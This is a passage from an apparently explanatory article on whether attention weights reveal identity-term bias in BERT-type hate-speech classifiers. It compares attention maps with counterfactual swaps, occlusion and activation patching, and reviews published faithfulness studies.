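where a′ᵢⱼ is the averaged weight. That weight already lies between 0 and 1, so its exponential lies between 1 and 2.72, and no token can end up with more than 2.72 times the share of another. Take ten tokens, of which one receives all the attention. After the second softmax it has e/(e + 9) = 0.232 and each of the others has 0.085, which gives an entropy of 2.229 nats. An even spread gives ln 10 = 2.303. Everything between total concentration and total evenness therefore fits into a range of 0.07 nats, where the ordinary formula would use the whole range from 0 to 2.303.

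A range that narrow makes text length decisive. With nine tokens the maximum is ln 9 = 2.197, which is below the minimum for ten. The same is true at any length, because the minimum for n + 1 tokens is

ln(e + n) − e/(e + n)

and this always exceeds ln n. By the printed formula, then, every word in a shorter text has lower entropy than every word in a longer one, no matter what it attends to. Words that tend to occur in short posts will drift to the bottom of a ranking by average entropy, and "shut" and "okay" could well be such words. Their association with hateful texts may still play a part. Comparing words only within texts of the same length would separate the two explanations.

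Released code does not always match the formula in the paper, so anyone who uses Attanasio and colleagues' code should check whether it contains the second softmax. If it doesn't, the ordinary formula applies and the problem is milder, because the maximum entropy, ln n, still grows with the number of tokens n, but the ranges for texts of different lengths overlap. Dividing each entropy by ln n then makes those texts roughly comparable. The division does not fix the version with two softmaxes, because it leaves every ten-token text with a value between 0.97 and 1.

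Low entropy isn't a fault in itself. *Regularizing the Entropy Landscape of Self-Attention* describes a training penalty on overly broad attention that improved the next-word predictions of GPT-2-type models by up to 20% on the standard measure. In *LookSharp*, Mali and Shelhamer (2026) narrowed the [CLS] attention of an image classifier while it was in use, and the classifier became more robust to unfamiliar images. Neither result is about hate speech, but both count against treating low entropy as a defect without further evidence.

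### Baselines for "disproportionate"

"Too much" needs a standard of comparison. Suppose we use the [CLS] row, averaged over heads and with [SEP] removed, and "Muslim" receives 0.375 of the attention in the sentence about the neighbour. The table adds invented values for four comparisons.

| Baseline | Share of attention | Ratio of 0.375 to the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Even spread over eight words | 0.125 | 3.0 |
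| "Retired" in place of "Muslim" | 0.31 | 1.2 |
| "Christian" in place of "Muslim" | 0.36 | 1.04 |
| "Muslim" before fine-tuning | 0.34 | 1.1 |

The rows after the first suggest that the model gives a lot of attention to whatever word comes before "neighbour", and that it did so before it was trained on any toxic comments. The first row alone would make the model seem to focus excessively on "Muslim" in particular.

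An even spread is the most common baseline and the weakest. It assumes that an unbiased model would give "Muslim" and "the" equal attention, which no useful model does. The ratio also depends on which tokens are counted. The same weight of 0.15 is 1.35 times an even spread over nine tokens including [SEP], 3 times an even spread over the eight words left when [SEP] is removed and the weights are rescaled, and 4.2 times the average of the other seven words. Clark and colleagues' use of 1/64 as the baseline for [SEP] was sound because a share of over half exceeds it some thirtyfold, too large a gap for a different denominator to close, but claims about identity terms rarely rest on a gap that large.

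A matched neutral word is a fairer standard. It should fit the same slot, as "retired" does, so that grammar and position stay the same and heads that track the next or previous token don't affect the comparison. It should also have the same number of tokens, because summing attention over a word's pieces favours split words, and it should be about as common. In Kobayashi and colleagues' data, rarer words had longer vectors and, once special tokens and punctuation were excluded, also received somewhat more attention (a correlation of 0.28). Any single neutral word may be unusual in an unforeseen way, so it is better to try several dozen and see where the identity term ranks among them. "Disproportionate" then has a definite meaning, for example that "Muslim" receives more attention than 48 of 50 matched words across many different sentences.

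Even if a religious group's term gets more attention than neutral words, the model may not be treating that group differently from others. Religion may be informative in a hate speech dataset, and BERT may attend to "Christian" and "Jewish" just as much. A claim about unequal treatment therefore needs a comparison with another group's term in the same position, the counterfactual swap also used to compare predictions. The swap won't reveal a model that attends far too much to every religion, because the terms will all get similar attention, so it makes sense to compare against neutral words as well.

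The swap is more useful than the other baselines because it measures changes in both attention and the toxicity score. Replacing "Muslim" with "Christian" and running the model again gives a second attention map and a second score. If attention barely changes while the score falls from 0.81 to 0.22, something other than the amount of attention is responsible, perhaps the content of the value vectors. If attention falls sharply but the score doesn't change, the difference in attention is harmless for this text.

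The last baseline is the same word in the same text before fine-tuning, which shows what training on toxic comments added. Pretrained BERT already has attention sinks and heads that attend to neighbouring words, and an attention map of the finished classifier can't show which patterns are new. Because fine-tuning starts from the pretrained weights, one can compare each head with its own earlier state instead of comparing averages. A rise in attention to "Muslim" from 0.34 to 0.375 would be weak evidence that the model learned to single out the word. A rise from 0.10 to 0.375 would be much stronger evidence, provided that attention to matched neutral words did not rise by the same amount, since fine-tuning may also teach [CLS] to attend more to content words in general.

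An unchanged share of attention would not show that the classifier is unbiased either, because fine-tuning also changes the value vectors and the final formula. "Muslim" may receive the same 0.34 before and after fine-tuning, yet contribute to a toxic prediction only afterward.

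## Testing whether the attended word drives the prediction

A suitable baseline can show that "Muslim" receives more attention than comparable words. Testing whether the word also drives the prediction requires changing the word, or how the model processes it, and measuring how much the toxicity score changes. Researchers have disagreed since 2019 about how well attention weights predict the results of such experiments. In most of their tests, the weights predicted the results better than chance, but not nearly well enough to replace the experiments.

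### Why attention and influence can differ

A BERT-type classifier mixes information between words in every layer, so [CLS] can pick up information about "Muslim" from another word's vector. A map of the upper layers may therefore show little attention to "Muslim" even though the classifier depends on it. Value vectors also differ in length and direction, so an attended word may contribute little to the prediction or even push it towards "not toxic".

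Information can also bypass attention through the residual connection, which carries each token's previous vector forward. Suppose a head in layer 2 copies "Muslim" into the [CLS] vector. The copy can remain there through layer 12 even if no later head attends to the word, and the small network in each layer can amplify it. That one weight in layer 2 would then affect the prediction more than dozens of large weights in later layers, and averaging the weights over all layers would hide its importance.

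### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation is faithful to the degree that it reflects what produced the prediction, and plausible to the degree that people find it convincing. In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) count an explanation of a wrong prediction as faithful if it identifies what led to the error, which is what an audit for bias needs. Plausibility is a poor guide in such an audit because people reading an attention map usually suspect the identity term already. A high attention weight on "Muslim" will convince them whether or not the word affected the score.

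In *Fine-grained Sentiment Analysis with Faithful Attention*, Zhong, Shao and McKeown (2019) measured faithfulness and plausibility separately. Their model, a recurrent network with one attention layer, predicted how one party in a sentence feels about another, as in "I respect my collaborator". To measure faithfulness, they masked each word in turn to find which one lowered the model's confidence most when masked. They then counted how many words a reader would have to check, in descending order of attention weight, before reaching that word. To measure plausibility, they compared the weights with the words that annotators had marked, or asked crowd workers which of two attention maps explained the sentiment better.

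In one of Zhong and colleagues' tasks, ordinary attention failed the faithfulness test because it did not focus on the words the model relied on. When they trained the attention to match the words annotators had chosen, it became faithful, and the model's performance rose by four to eight points. Attention can therefore be trained to track influence, but a standard classifier has not had this training. Mylonas and colleagues compared ways of extracting attention by their agreement with annotators, which is evidence only of plausibility.

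### The dispute over attention as explanation

*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) started the dispute with a much simpler model than BERT. The model was a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that reads a text once in each direction and produces a vector for every word. A single attention layer takes a weighted average of these vectors, and a final formula turns the average into a prediction. Jain and Wallace trained the model on several tasks, including classifying film reviews, news, tweets and hospital notes.

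Jain and Wallace (2019) reasoned that if attention explains a prediction, the words with the largest weights should matter most to the output. They measured each word's importance by deleting it (leave-one-out, a form of occlusion) and by gradients, which estimate how much a tiny change to a word's input would change the output. They then compared each importance ranking with the attention ranking using Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings put every pair of words in the same order and 0 if they agree on only half of the pairs.

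| Task | BiLSTM: attention and gradients | BiLSTM: attention and leave-one-out | Averaging model: attention and gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews (SST) | 0.40 / 0.38 | 0.34 / 0.33 | 0.69 / 0.69 |
| Drug reactions in tweets | 0.45 / 0.45 | 0.29 / 0.40 | 0.71 / 0.71 |
| Baseball or hockey posts | 0.08 / 0.13 | 0.05 / 0.14 | 0.65 / 0.66 |
| Diabetes in hospital notes | 0.47 / 0.38 | 0.44 / 0.38 | 0.68 / 0.68 |

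*Mean Kendall correlations from Jain and Wallace, for texts that the model assigned to each of the two classes.*

A τ of 0.40 means that the two rankings agree on 70% of word pairs and disagree on 30%. For the posts about baseball and hockey, the agreement is barely better than chance. Texts contain many irrelevant words whose order is arbitrary, and Jain and Wallace concede that this noise may lower τ. But the noise should have affected all the rankings, and leave-one-out still agreed better with gradients than with attention, by a τ difference of more than 0.2 on average.

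The last column shows the correlations for a model without a recurrent network, which transforms each word separately before the attention layer averages the results. They are much higher. This suggests that the problem arises mainly because the BiLSTM mixes information from other words into each vector before attention is applied, while the map assigns each vector's weight to a single word.

In a second experiment, Jain and Wallace kept the word vectors fixed and changed only the attention weights. One negative review contained the phrase "what a waste of time", and the attention map highlighted "waste". They found other weights that highlighted "was" instead and left the prediction at 0.01. Randomly shuffling the weights changed the prediction by a median of only 0.006. For many other texts, they found weights that were almost as different from the originals as their measure allows but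 changed the output by at most 0.01.

Texts that the model classified as mentioning diabetes were an exception. Shuffling the weights changed those predictions a lot, probably because a few words indicate the disease very reliably. An identity term may be a similarly strong signal in a toxicity classifier if, for example, "gay" occurs mostly in toxic comments in the training data. Attention could then be more informative about identity-term bias than the averages suggest, but Jain and Wallace did not test this on toxic language.

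Serrano and Smith used an easier test for attention, asking whether the weights correctly rank the vectors that enter the attention layer, regardless of how those vectors relate to the original words. Their models sorted questions by topic and reviews by rating, and most had a recurrent or convolutional encoder (the part that mixes words before attention). To test this, they set one weight to zero, rescaled the rest to add up to 1, and recomputed the output.

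Removing the item with the largest weight usually changed the output more than removing a random item, but the difference was often close to zero, even when one weight exceeded the other by 0.4. In the main model tested, neither removal changed the predicted class in 84% to 90% of texts, depending on the dataset. This is partly because texts can contain redundant information. For example, a question about sport may mention sport in several sentences, any of which is enough to classify it.

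The researchers also removed items one at a time, in ranked order, until the predicted class changed. A better ranking should need fewer removals. For every model with an encoder, ranking by gradient needed fewer removals than ranking by attention on at least 1.6 times as many texts as it needed more. In models without an encoder, attention did about as well as gradients or better, which again suggests that the main problem is the encoder's mixing of information between items.

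Wiegreffe and Pinter, who also used recurrent networks, replied to Jain and Wallace in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019). They objected mainly that Jain and Wallace detached the attention weights from the parameters that compute them and searched for new weights for each text separately. A trained model might never produce such weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter instead trained a complete model to make similar predictions with different attention weights, so a single set of parameters had to work for all texts. They also proposed checking whether attention helps by comparing the model with one whose attention weights are uniform, and measuring how much the weights vary between training runs.

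They also deny that an explanation must be unique. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) reports their argument that attention is "an explanation, not the explanation", and finds no definitive theoretical support for either side. This defence is of limited help to a claim about bias. Someone who says that "Muslim" drives the toxicity score is predicting what happens when the word changes, and an attention map that gives only one of several possible explanations can't confirm that prediction.

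How far the results carry over to BERT is uncertain. Its twelve layers give words more chances to mix than one recurrent network does, which should make attention a worse guide to influence. But some of its 144 heads may track influence well, and Serrano and Smith warn that multi-head attention could behave differently. Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021), in *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification*, provide slightly more direct evidence. They tested five encoders, including BERT, with an extra attention layer on top, and deleted the most attended word from each text. Averaged over the encoders and five datasets, this changed the predicted class in 8.4% of texts with one type of attention and 5.4% with another. When they multiplied each weight by its gradient before choosing the word, the rates were 11.7% and 8.2%. One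 dataset consists of hospital notes averaging 2,180 words, where deleting a single word can rarely have much effect, so text length accounts for some of the low rates, but it less easily explains the gain from gradients.

In *On explaining with attention matrices*, Naim and Asher (2024) argue that the formal case against attention in transformers is mistaken. They extract an "efficient" part of each attention matrix by leaving out the components that don't affect the output. They report that, in tasks that depend on context, this part provides minimally necessary and sufficient conditions for the model's output. Their result supports the view that attention as a whole does something in a transformer, but it doesn't justify relying on the ordinary heat map, which shows the raw weights before any such extraction.

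### The sign problem

Even a perfect ranking by importance would leave open whether a word raises or lowers the score. Take an invented model with a single attention layer and the sentence "Those idiots insulted my Muslim neighbour". Suppose "Muslim" has a weight of 0.5 and its value vector lowers the toxicity score, with a push of −1.2. "Idiots" has a weight of 0.2 and a push of +6, and the other words share 0.3 and push in neither direction. The sum is

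0.5 × (−1.2) + 0.2 × 6 = 0.6

which the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−0.6)), turns into a probability of 0.65. Now block "Muslim" and rescale the other weights to add up to 1. "Idiots" gets 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, the sum becomes 2.4, and the probability rises to 0.92. The classifier calls the text toxic in spite of the word it attends to most.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, measured how often the most attended input works against the model's prediction. They removed the input with the largest attention weight and counted the cases where the model became more confident in its original prediction. The table gives the share of such cases for raw attention and for three variants that use gradients.

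| Score | Yelp reviews | News topics | Questions about images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Weight × sign of gradient | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| Weight × size of gradient | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.25 |
| Weight × gradient | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.06 |

*Share of cases in which the top-ranked input had the opposite effect to the one its score indicated, from Liu and colleagues.*

In nearly a third of the Yelp cases, the word that a heat map would highlight worked against the prediction. Multiplying each weight by its gradient almost removes the problem and requires only one backward pass through the model. Common tests of faithfulness did not reveal the problem, because explanations with many such errors scored about as well as those with few, presumably because the tests average over many words.

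Liu and colleagues classified text with recurrent and convolutional networks that had one attention layer, and tested transformers only on questions about images. The error rates for text may therefore differ in BERT, but they are unlikely to be lower, since errors became more frequent when Liu and colleagues added layers to their text models. Anyone who reports attention weights in a toxicity classifier should at least report the gradient's sign with them.

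### Evidence from newer language models

In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) changed attention directly in small generative models. They suspected that articles, prepositions and punctuation help a model remember context. To test this, they added a constant to these tokens' matching scores before softmax, which raises their attention weights in every head and layer. At the strongest setting, the weights rose by 16% to 24%, for example from 0.0112 to 0.0139 in LLaMA-3.2-1B.

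Predictions hardly improved. GPT-2 and LLaMA-3.2-1B showed no significant gain, and OPT-1.3B did slightly better at short distances and slightly worse at long ones. LLaMA-3.2-3B got worse, but only two runs support that result. By contrast, inserting new commas at clause boundaries harmed predictions less than inserting random words, and sometimes improved them. Dangal and Shakya conclude that these tokens contribute through what their vectors contain rather than how much attention they receive.

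This finding is only a caution for toxicity classifiers. The models predict the next word, the extra attention went to words like "of" instead of identity terms, and Dangal and Shakya confirmed the increase only for tokens five positions back. A small increase across all function words is also very different from extra attention to one word that a classifier has learned to treat as toxic.

The work by Cheng, Geuter and colleagues (2026) in *Jevidence* is more relevant because it deals with classifiers, though ones built from generative models with 4 to 31 billion parameters. These models read a document and a question and choose among fixed answers. For thousands of questions, Cheng and colleagues removed each sentence of the document in turn and recorded how much the probability of the chosen answer fell. They then trained a linear formula to predict these effects from the attention each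 head gave to the sentence.

Negative weights made up 43% to 47% of the formula's total absolute weight, so it subtracted the attention of many heads. If more attention always meant more influence, the formula would mostly add them. Cheng and colleagues infer that some heads attend to the opposite of the evidence, but a linear formula may also subtract one head to correct for another that behaves similarly. In either case, a plain average over heads adds attention weights that the best linear predictor would partly subtract. The useful heads were also spread widely, with larger weights in the middle layers than in the last ones, which people often choose for their maps.

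The trained formula was good at finding the sentences that human annotators had marked as evidence, even when the model chose the wrong answer. Cheng and colleagues wanted to find evidence relevant to a question, which they distinguish from the information that influenced the model. This is useful in a search tool, but an auditor needs to know what influenced the model, and a method that highlights the right evidence when the model is wrong may not show what caused the mistake. Results for whole sentences also do not establish how well attention ranks single words such as "Muslim".

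### Swapping the word

All this evidence makes it unsafe to infer influence from a map, but the influence of a particular word is easy enough to test. The simplest test is the counterfactual swap. Suppose "My Muslim neighbour bakes bread for the street" scores 0.81 and the same sentence with "Christian" scores 0.22. The swap effect is

0.81 − 0.22 = 0.59

and since nothing else in the text has changed, the choice of word caused the difference. The test needs no access to the model's internals, and both sentences are natural. It also bears directly on unequal treatment, which removing the word would not.

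The measured effect of a word depends on what replaces it. Swapping one religion for another can't show whether a classifier reacts to every religion in the same way, so the analyst should also try neutral words such as "retired". Replacements that change the meaning or truth of a sentence cause the same problems here as in measuring bias.

A small effect from swapping one word doesn't show that the classifier ignores the group, because other words in the sentence may also signal it. For example, "The Muslim baker stopped at the mosque" might score 0.74 and fall only to 0.72 when "Christian" replaces "Muslim", because "mosque" is enough to keep the score high. Changing both words, to "The Christian baker stopped at the church", might bring it down to 0.19.

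Effects can also be hard to see when scores are close to 0 or 1. A fall from 0.99 to 0.98 looks negligible, but in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), the score falls from 4.60 to 3.89. The same change in log-odds would lower a probability of 0.50 to 0.33. Log-odds are therefore better for comparing texts with extreme scores, even if the difference has no practical effect on which comments a site removes.

### Removing the word

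Occlusion compares the text with a version that lacks the word:

occlusion effect = p(text) − p(text without the word)

Occlusion shows whether the identity term's presence affects the prediction, without comparing it with a term for another group. It would therefore also expose a classifier that reacts equally to all religions. It can also be applied to every word in a text, to compare the identity term's effect with that of words like "neighbour" or "bread".

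"Without the word" can mean deleting the word, replacing it with BERT's [MASK] token, or leaving it in place but stopping the other tokens from attending to it. Deletion works in "My neighbour bakes bread", but turns "As a Muslim, I agree" into "As a, I agree". The [MASK] token keeps the sentence's length and shape, but it doesn't appear in the ordinary comments used to fine-tune the classifier. If the score of our sentence falls from 0.81 to 0.19 after deletion and to 0.34 after masking, the two effects are 0.62 and 0.47, and part of the difference comes from the way the word was removed. Liu and colleagues used all three methods and averaged the results. Reporting the results separately as well would show how much the conclusion depends on the choice of method.

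Occlusion, like the swap, works less well when a text contains redundant cues. Cheng and colleagues found that removing one sentence at a time identified the annotated evidence about as well as their formula when a single sentence could change the prediction, but less well when a document contained the same evidence twice. Testing pairs of words helps with short comments, and a BERT classifier can process all 190 pairs in a 20-word text in moments.

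More complex attribution methods combine many such removals or use gradients. LIME, for example, removes random sets of words and fits a simple formula to the results. Such methods may themselves be biased toward certain positions or kinds of token. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, demonstrated this by fine-tuning BERT and ModernBERT on random sequences with random labels. Since there was nothing to learn, each position and each kind of token should have been equally likely to get the highest score.

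On sequences of 20 periods and commas, plain gradients strongly favoured the first position in ModernBERT, and another gradient method favoured periods over commas. On a scale from 0 (perfectly even) to 1, the position preference in ModernBERT was 0.66 for plain gradients but 0.07 for LIME. Two common measures of faithfulness were near zero for every method, so they did not reveal these preferences. The preferences were milder when Kamp and colleagues trained the models on a real task, finding statements about cause and effect. In BERT, however, the methods still favoured the last of three sentences, even though the researchers had presented the sentences in every possible order.

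In work on bias, position effects are most likely to mislead when the test sentences come from a template. In "I am a ⟨identity⟩ person", the identity term is always the fourth word, so a method that gives high scores to the fourth word whatever it is will always seem to detect reliance on identity. Testing neutral words in the same slot can reveal this problem. If "tall" scores as high as "gay", the score may be due to the method, the position or the sentence frame.

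### Blocking attention to the word

Swaps and occlusion show that a word matters but not how it influences the prediction. Blocking attention to the word tests one possible route. The analyst sets the matching scores for "Muslim" to a very large negative number before softmax. This makes the other tokens' attention weights on "Muslim" practically zero and spreads their attention over the remaining tokens.

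In Serrano and Smith's models, blocking attention to a word removes everything its vector contributes, because the prediction depends only on the weighted average. In BERT, the result depends on which layers are blocked. Blocking the word in all twelve prevents every other token, including [CLS], from receiving anything from it. Only its position in the text remains, so this amounts to occlusion without shortening the sentence. The `attention_mask` setting in Hugging Face's library blocks the word in all layers at once. Blocking it only in the last layer tests much less, since other vectors may already contain information from the word.

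Varying the range of blocked layers makes the test more informative. Suppose that in the invented sentence, which originally scored 0.81, blocking all layers gives 0.31, blocking layers 5 to 12 gives 0.58, and blocking layer 12 alone gives 0.80. Much of the word's influence must then have moved to other positions in the first four layers, and a last-layer map would be the wrong place to look for it, whatever its weights.

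The rescaling can itself change the score. If "Muslim" had 0.60 of a head's attention, blocking it multiplies every other weight by 1/0.40 = 2.5, so the score may change because another word now has much more weight. Without rescaling, the head's output would shrink, which Serrano and Smith avoided because such outputs did not occur in training. Both methods are unnatural, so the analyst should also block matched neutral words and see whether the score changes as much.

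Blocking also tests what happens when the model can't attend to "Muslim" at all, but the complaint is usually that the model attends to the word too much. A classifier might need to attend to the word somewhat to tell an insult from a compliment.

### Replacing the word's internal representation

The most precise test, activation patching, copies a piece of one computation into another. The analyst runs the classifier on the "Christian" sentence and saves the vector at the position of that word after, say, layer 4. They then run the "Muslim" sentence, replace the corresponding vector with the saved one, and let the remaining layers finish. If the score moves towards 0.22, the vector at that position still carried the difference between the two words. The share of the difference that a patch removes is

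(0.81 − patched score) / (0.81 − 0.22)

| Vector replaced at the word's position | Toxicity score | Share of the difference removed |
|---|---|---|
| Before layer 1 | 0.22 | 100% |
| After layer 4 | 0.45 | 61% |
| After layer 8 | 0.73 | 14% |
| After layer 12 | 0.81 | 0% |

*Invented results for "My Muslim neighbour bakes bread for the street".*

The first and last rows follow from the design, provided that both words consist of one token. Replacing the vector before layer 1 is the same as swapping the word. After layer 12 the classifier reads only [CLS], so replacing the word's vector there has no effect. The rows between them show at which layers information moves from the word's position to other positions.

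Patching can also test the complaint that the classifier attends too much to "Muslim". The analyst can keep the "Muslim" sentence but force every head to use the attention weights from the "Christian" run. If this lowers the score only from 0.81 to 0.77, while keeping the original weights and copying in the value vectors of "Christian" lowers it to 0.29, then the high score comes mainly from the value vectors of "Muslim", not from the extra attention to the word. If copying the weights lowered the score to 0.29 instead, the complaint would have good support. The other tests separate these two explanations less clearly.

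Patching combines two runs, so the model may reach a state that no real sentence produces. The result also applies only to the two sentences compared, and other vectors may carry the same information. Anyone who tries enough patches across twelve layers and many positions will find one with a large effect, so it is wise to choose the patches in advance and to try equally large changes elsewhere in the model.

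Ranjbar, Momtazi and Homayounpoor (2026), in *Gated Concept Adapters*, used a control of this kind in a toxicity classifier based on ModernBERT. They added modules that summarise the text in a small set of numbers, and the prediction depends on these numbers. They switched off the numbers that most supported a prediction, then switched off equally many at random and compared the effects. A much larger effect from the supporting numbers shows that the classifier uses them. Ranjbar and colleagues stress that it doesn't prove that each number has a clear meaning or that the whole causal path runs through them. The added modules also change the model, so the results may not hold for the same classifier without them.

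### Combining attention with the swap

Most audits will not need patching. A map and a swap are easy to obtain for any text, and together they are much more informative than the map alone. In the table below, attention is high if the identity term receives a larger share than at least 48 of 50 matched neutral words in the same slot. A swap effect is large if the toxicity score changes by more than 0.20. Both thresholds are arbitrary, and the analyst should set them before looking at the results.

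| | Large swap effect | Small swap effect |
|---|---|---|
| **High attention** | "The Muslim family next door is lovely." Attention 0.42. Score 0.78; with "Christian", 0.21. The word drives the score, and attention to it may be part of the reason. | "A gay couple bought the bakery." Attention 0.40. Score 0.08; with "straight", 0.07. The classifier attends to the word but treats both groups alike here. |
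| **Low attention** | "Two women gave the opening talk." Attention 0.05. Score 0.66; with "men", 0.18. The word drives the score although the map shows nothing unusual. | "The Jewish museum opens at ten." Attention 0.06. Score 0.05; with "Buddhist", 0.06. Neither result suggests bias from this word in this text. |

*Invented examples. Attention is the share that [CLS] gives to the identity term, averaged over heads and layers, with special tokens removed.*

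People who attribute bias to attention have in mind examples like the sentence about the Muslim family. This example supports the claim that the classifier treats the text unfairly, but swapping "Muslim" for "Christian" would support that claim just as well without the attention weights. The example doesn't show whether attention causes the high score, because the vector for "Muslim" might produce a high score even with an ordinary share of attention. Rerunning the "Muslim" sentence with the attention weights from the "Christian" run would help to decide this.

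High attention on "gay" in "A gay couple bought the bakery" is no reason to accuse the classifier of bias, however damning the heat map looks. The word may carry information that doesn't affect this prediction, or another contribution may offset its effect. It is still worth replacing the word with a neutral one. If "A young couple bought the bakery" also scores about 0.08, the classifier seems to handle the original sentence well, whatever it attends to.

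An auditor who relied on the map would miss the classifier's serious error on the sentence about the two women. Information about "women" may have reached [CLS] through "talk", or through one early head whose weight was lost in the average. Finding a head among the 144 maps that attends strongly to "women" would not establish the cause, because only an intervention on that head could show that it affects the prediction. The fall from 0.66 to 0.18 is the evidence of bias, whatever the map shows.

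The result for the Jewish museum is reassuring only about that word in that sentence. "Synagogue" could still raise the score, and so could "Jewish" in a sentence about politics. A classifier that scores every mention of religion slightly too high would also pass this test.

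## How well attention identifies biased predictions

Invented sentences can show that attention and the swap effect sometimes disagree, but not how often they disagree in real comments. Wang and colleagues measured this for sixteen variants of attribution methods, including three based on attention. In a BERT classifier, swapping a racial term tended to change the prediction more when the term had received more attention. This relationship was about as strong as the one for occlusion, but it almost disappeared in a generative model.

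### The design of the experiment

The comments came from the Civil Comments and Jigsaw collections and mentioned race (Black or white), gender (female or male) or religion (Christian, Muslim or Jewish). Each comment contained terms for only one of the groups compared. Wang and colleagues removed comments with slurs, because a slur is a legitimate reason to classify a comment as toxic. The Civil Comments test sets had 2,000 comments per racial group, 2,000 per gender and 1,000 per religion. The Jigsaw test sets had 400, 800 and 200, respectively.

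The researchers fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa, which shares BERT's basic design, on comments of this kind. They did not fine-tune the three generative models (Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters and Qwen3 with 4 and 8 billion), but prompted each with a definition of toxicity, the comment and a yes-or-no question. They did not let these models reason step by step, because the answer would then depend mostly on the model's own reasoning text, which would make attributions to the comment hard to interpret.

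For each comment, the researchers computed individual unfairness, which is how much the predicted probability changes when the identity term is changed. They then ran each attribution method and recorded the identity term's score, called sensitive-token reliance. If a comment had several identity terms, they used the score with the largest absolute value. Summing or averaging the scores gave similar results.

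The fairness correlation is the Pearson correlation between reliance and individual unfairness across comments. A value of 1 means that the two rise together in a perfect straight line, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship. Wang and colleagues computed it separately for each pair of predicted class c and group g, for example all comments about Black people that the model called toxic, and averaged the absolute values over the K pairs:

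fairness correlation = (1/K) Σ |r(c, g)|

Race and gender have four such pairs each, and religion has six.

Separating the groups prevents a misleading result. Suppose that "Muslim" always receives about 0.10 of the attention and has an unfairness of about 4 points, while "Christian" receives 0.05 and has an unfairness of 1 point. The correlation across all comments would be high, but attention would not help identify which comments about Muslims the classifier had treated unfairly, because it hardly varies within that group.

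Averaging absolute values also gives a result slightly above zero even when the numbers are unrelated. For pairs of about 1,000 comments, chance alone would produce an average of roughly 0.025, so values of 0.02 to 0.04 are no evidence of a relationship.

Individual unfairness has no sign in this experiment, so a prediction counts as biased whether the identity term made the comment's toxicity score too high or too low. A method with a high fairness correlation finds predictions that depend on the group, but someone still has to check which group is treated worse.

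### Results for race

The table gives the fairness correlations for race on Civil Comments, along with comprehensiveness, a measure of faithfulness. To measure comprehensiveness, the researchers masked the 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens with the highest scores and recorded how much the model's confidence in its prediction fell. Higher values mean the method found words the model depended on.

| Attribution method | Fairness correlation: BERT | Fairness correlation: Qwen3-4B | Comprehensiveness: BERT | Comprehensiveness: Qwen3-4B |
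|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, absolute value | 0.66 | 0.26 | 0.79 | 22.48 |
| Occlusion | 0.62 | 0.27 | 13.16 | 20.05 |
| Raw attention | 0.62 | 0.14 | 4.50 | 10.34 |
| Attention rollout | 0.59 | 0.02 | 4.37 | 9.04 |
| Integrated gradients, length | 0.57 | 0.25 | 4.81 | 12.33 |
| Gradient, length | 0.50 | 0.32 | 4.82 | 12.30 |
| DeepLift, length | 0.50 | 0.31 | 4.72 | 12.44 |
| Input × gradient, length | 0.49 | 0.32 | 4.89 | 12.35 |
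| Attention flow | 0.47 | 0.04 | 4.01 | 10.57 |
| Integrated gradients, mean | 0.45 | 0.04 | 10.68 | 14.21 |
| DecompX | 0.40 | – | 16.08 | – |
| Input × gradient, mean | 0.30 | 0.17 | 7.44 | 9.99 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.21 | 0.02 | 5.99 | 11.49 |
| Gradient, mean | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.77 | 11.41 |
| DeepLift, mean | 0.06 | 0.06 | 1.68 | 10.78 |
| Progressive Inference | – | 0.025 | – | 10.32 |

*Results of Wang and colleagues for comments about race, without debiasing. DecompX is for BERT-type models only, and Progressive Inference for generative ones only.*

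Four of the methods appear twice because they compute one number for each dimension of a token's vector (768 in standard BERT), and these can be reduced to a single score by taking either their mean or their length (the L2 norm). The mean keeps the sign but lets positive and negative numbers cancel. The length avoids this cancellation but loses the sign. For the numbers 3, −3, 1 and −1, the mean is 0 and the length is √20 ≈ 4.5. This choice matters more than the choice of method. Plain gradients, for example, reach 0.50 with the length and 0.06 with the mean.

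In BERT, raw attention did as well as ordinary occlusion and better than every gradient method. It also did better than rollout and flow, the two techniques designed to improve on it. KernelSHAP, which estimates each word's contribution by removing many random combinations of words, scored only 0.21, although it needs far more computation.

Most methods had lower correlations in Qwen3-4B than in BERT, and the three based on attention fell the most. Raw attention fell to 0.14, and rollout and flow fell to about the level of chance. The best gradient methods reached only 0.32.

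Wang and colleagues don't explain why attention fails in this case, but the design of generative models suggests some reasons. In large language models the first token usually acts as an attention sink, so the other tokens get small and perhaps noisy weights. The comment also sits inside a longer prompt, and the model computes its answer at the end, after the word "Answer". Information about the identity term may reach that position through several other tokens. Unlike Qwen3-4B, BERT was also fine-tuned for this one task, which may have taught its heads to attend to whatever determines toxicity.

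### Other groups, models and data

Wang and colleagues give exact correlations for all methods only for race on Civil Comments, with BERT and Qwen3-4B. They chart the other results and conclude that occlusion and the length-based gradient methods do well with RoBERTa and the other generative models, for gender and religion, and on the Jigsaw comments. They don't claim this for raw attention, so its correlation of 0.62 should count as a result about race in one BERT classifier until someone has checked it on the model and groups at issue.

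Agreement between the two collections is also weaker confirmation than it seems, because both contain the same kind of writing. The second collection comes from Jigsaw's 2019 competition, which took its comments from the Civil Comments platform.

Low correlations occurred mainly in models with little unfairness to detect. This is a problem for gender because swapping it moved the BERT classifier's predictions by an average of only 0.66 percentage points, compared with 3.17 for race. When nearly all comments have an unfairness close to zero, small random differences largely determine their ranking. A low correlation can mean either that the attribution method is poor or that the model is nearly fair, and the average individual unfairness shows which is more likely.

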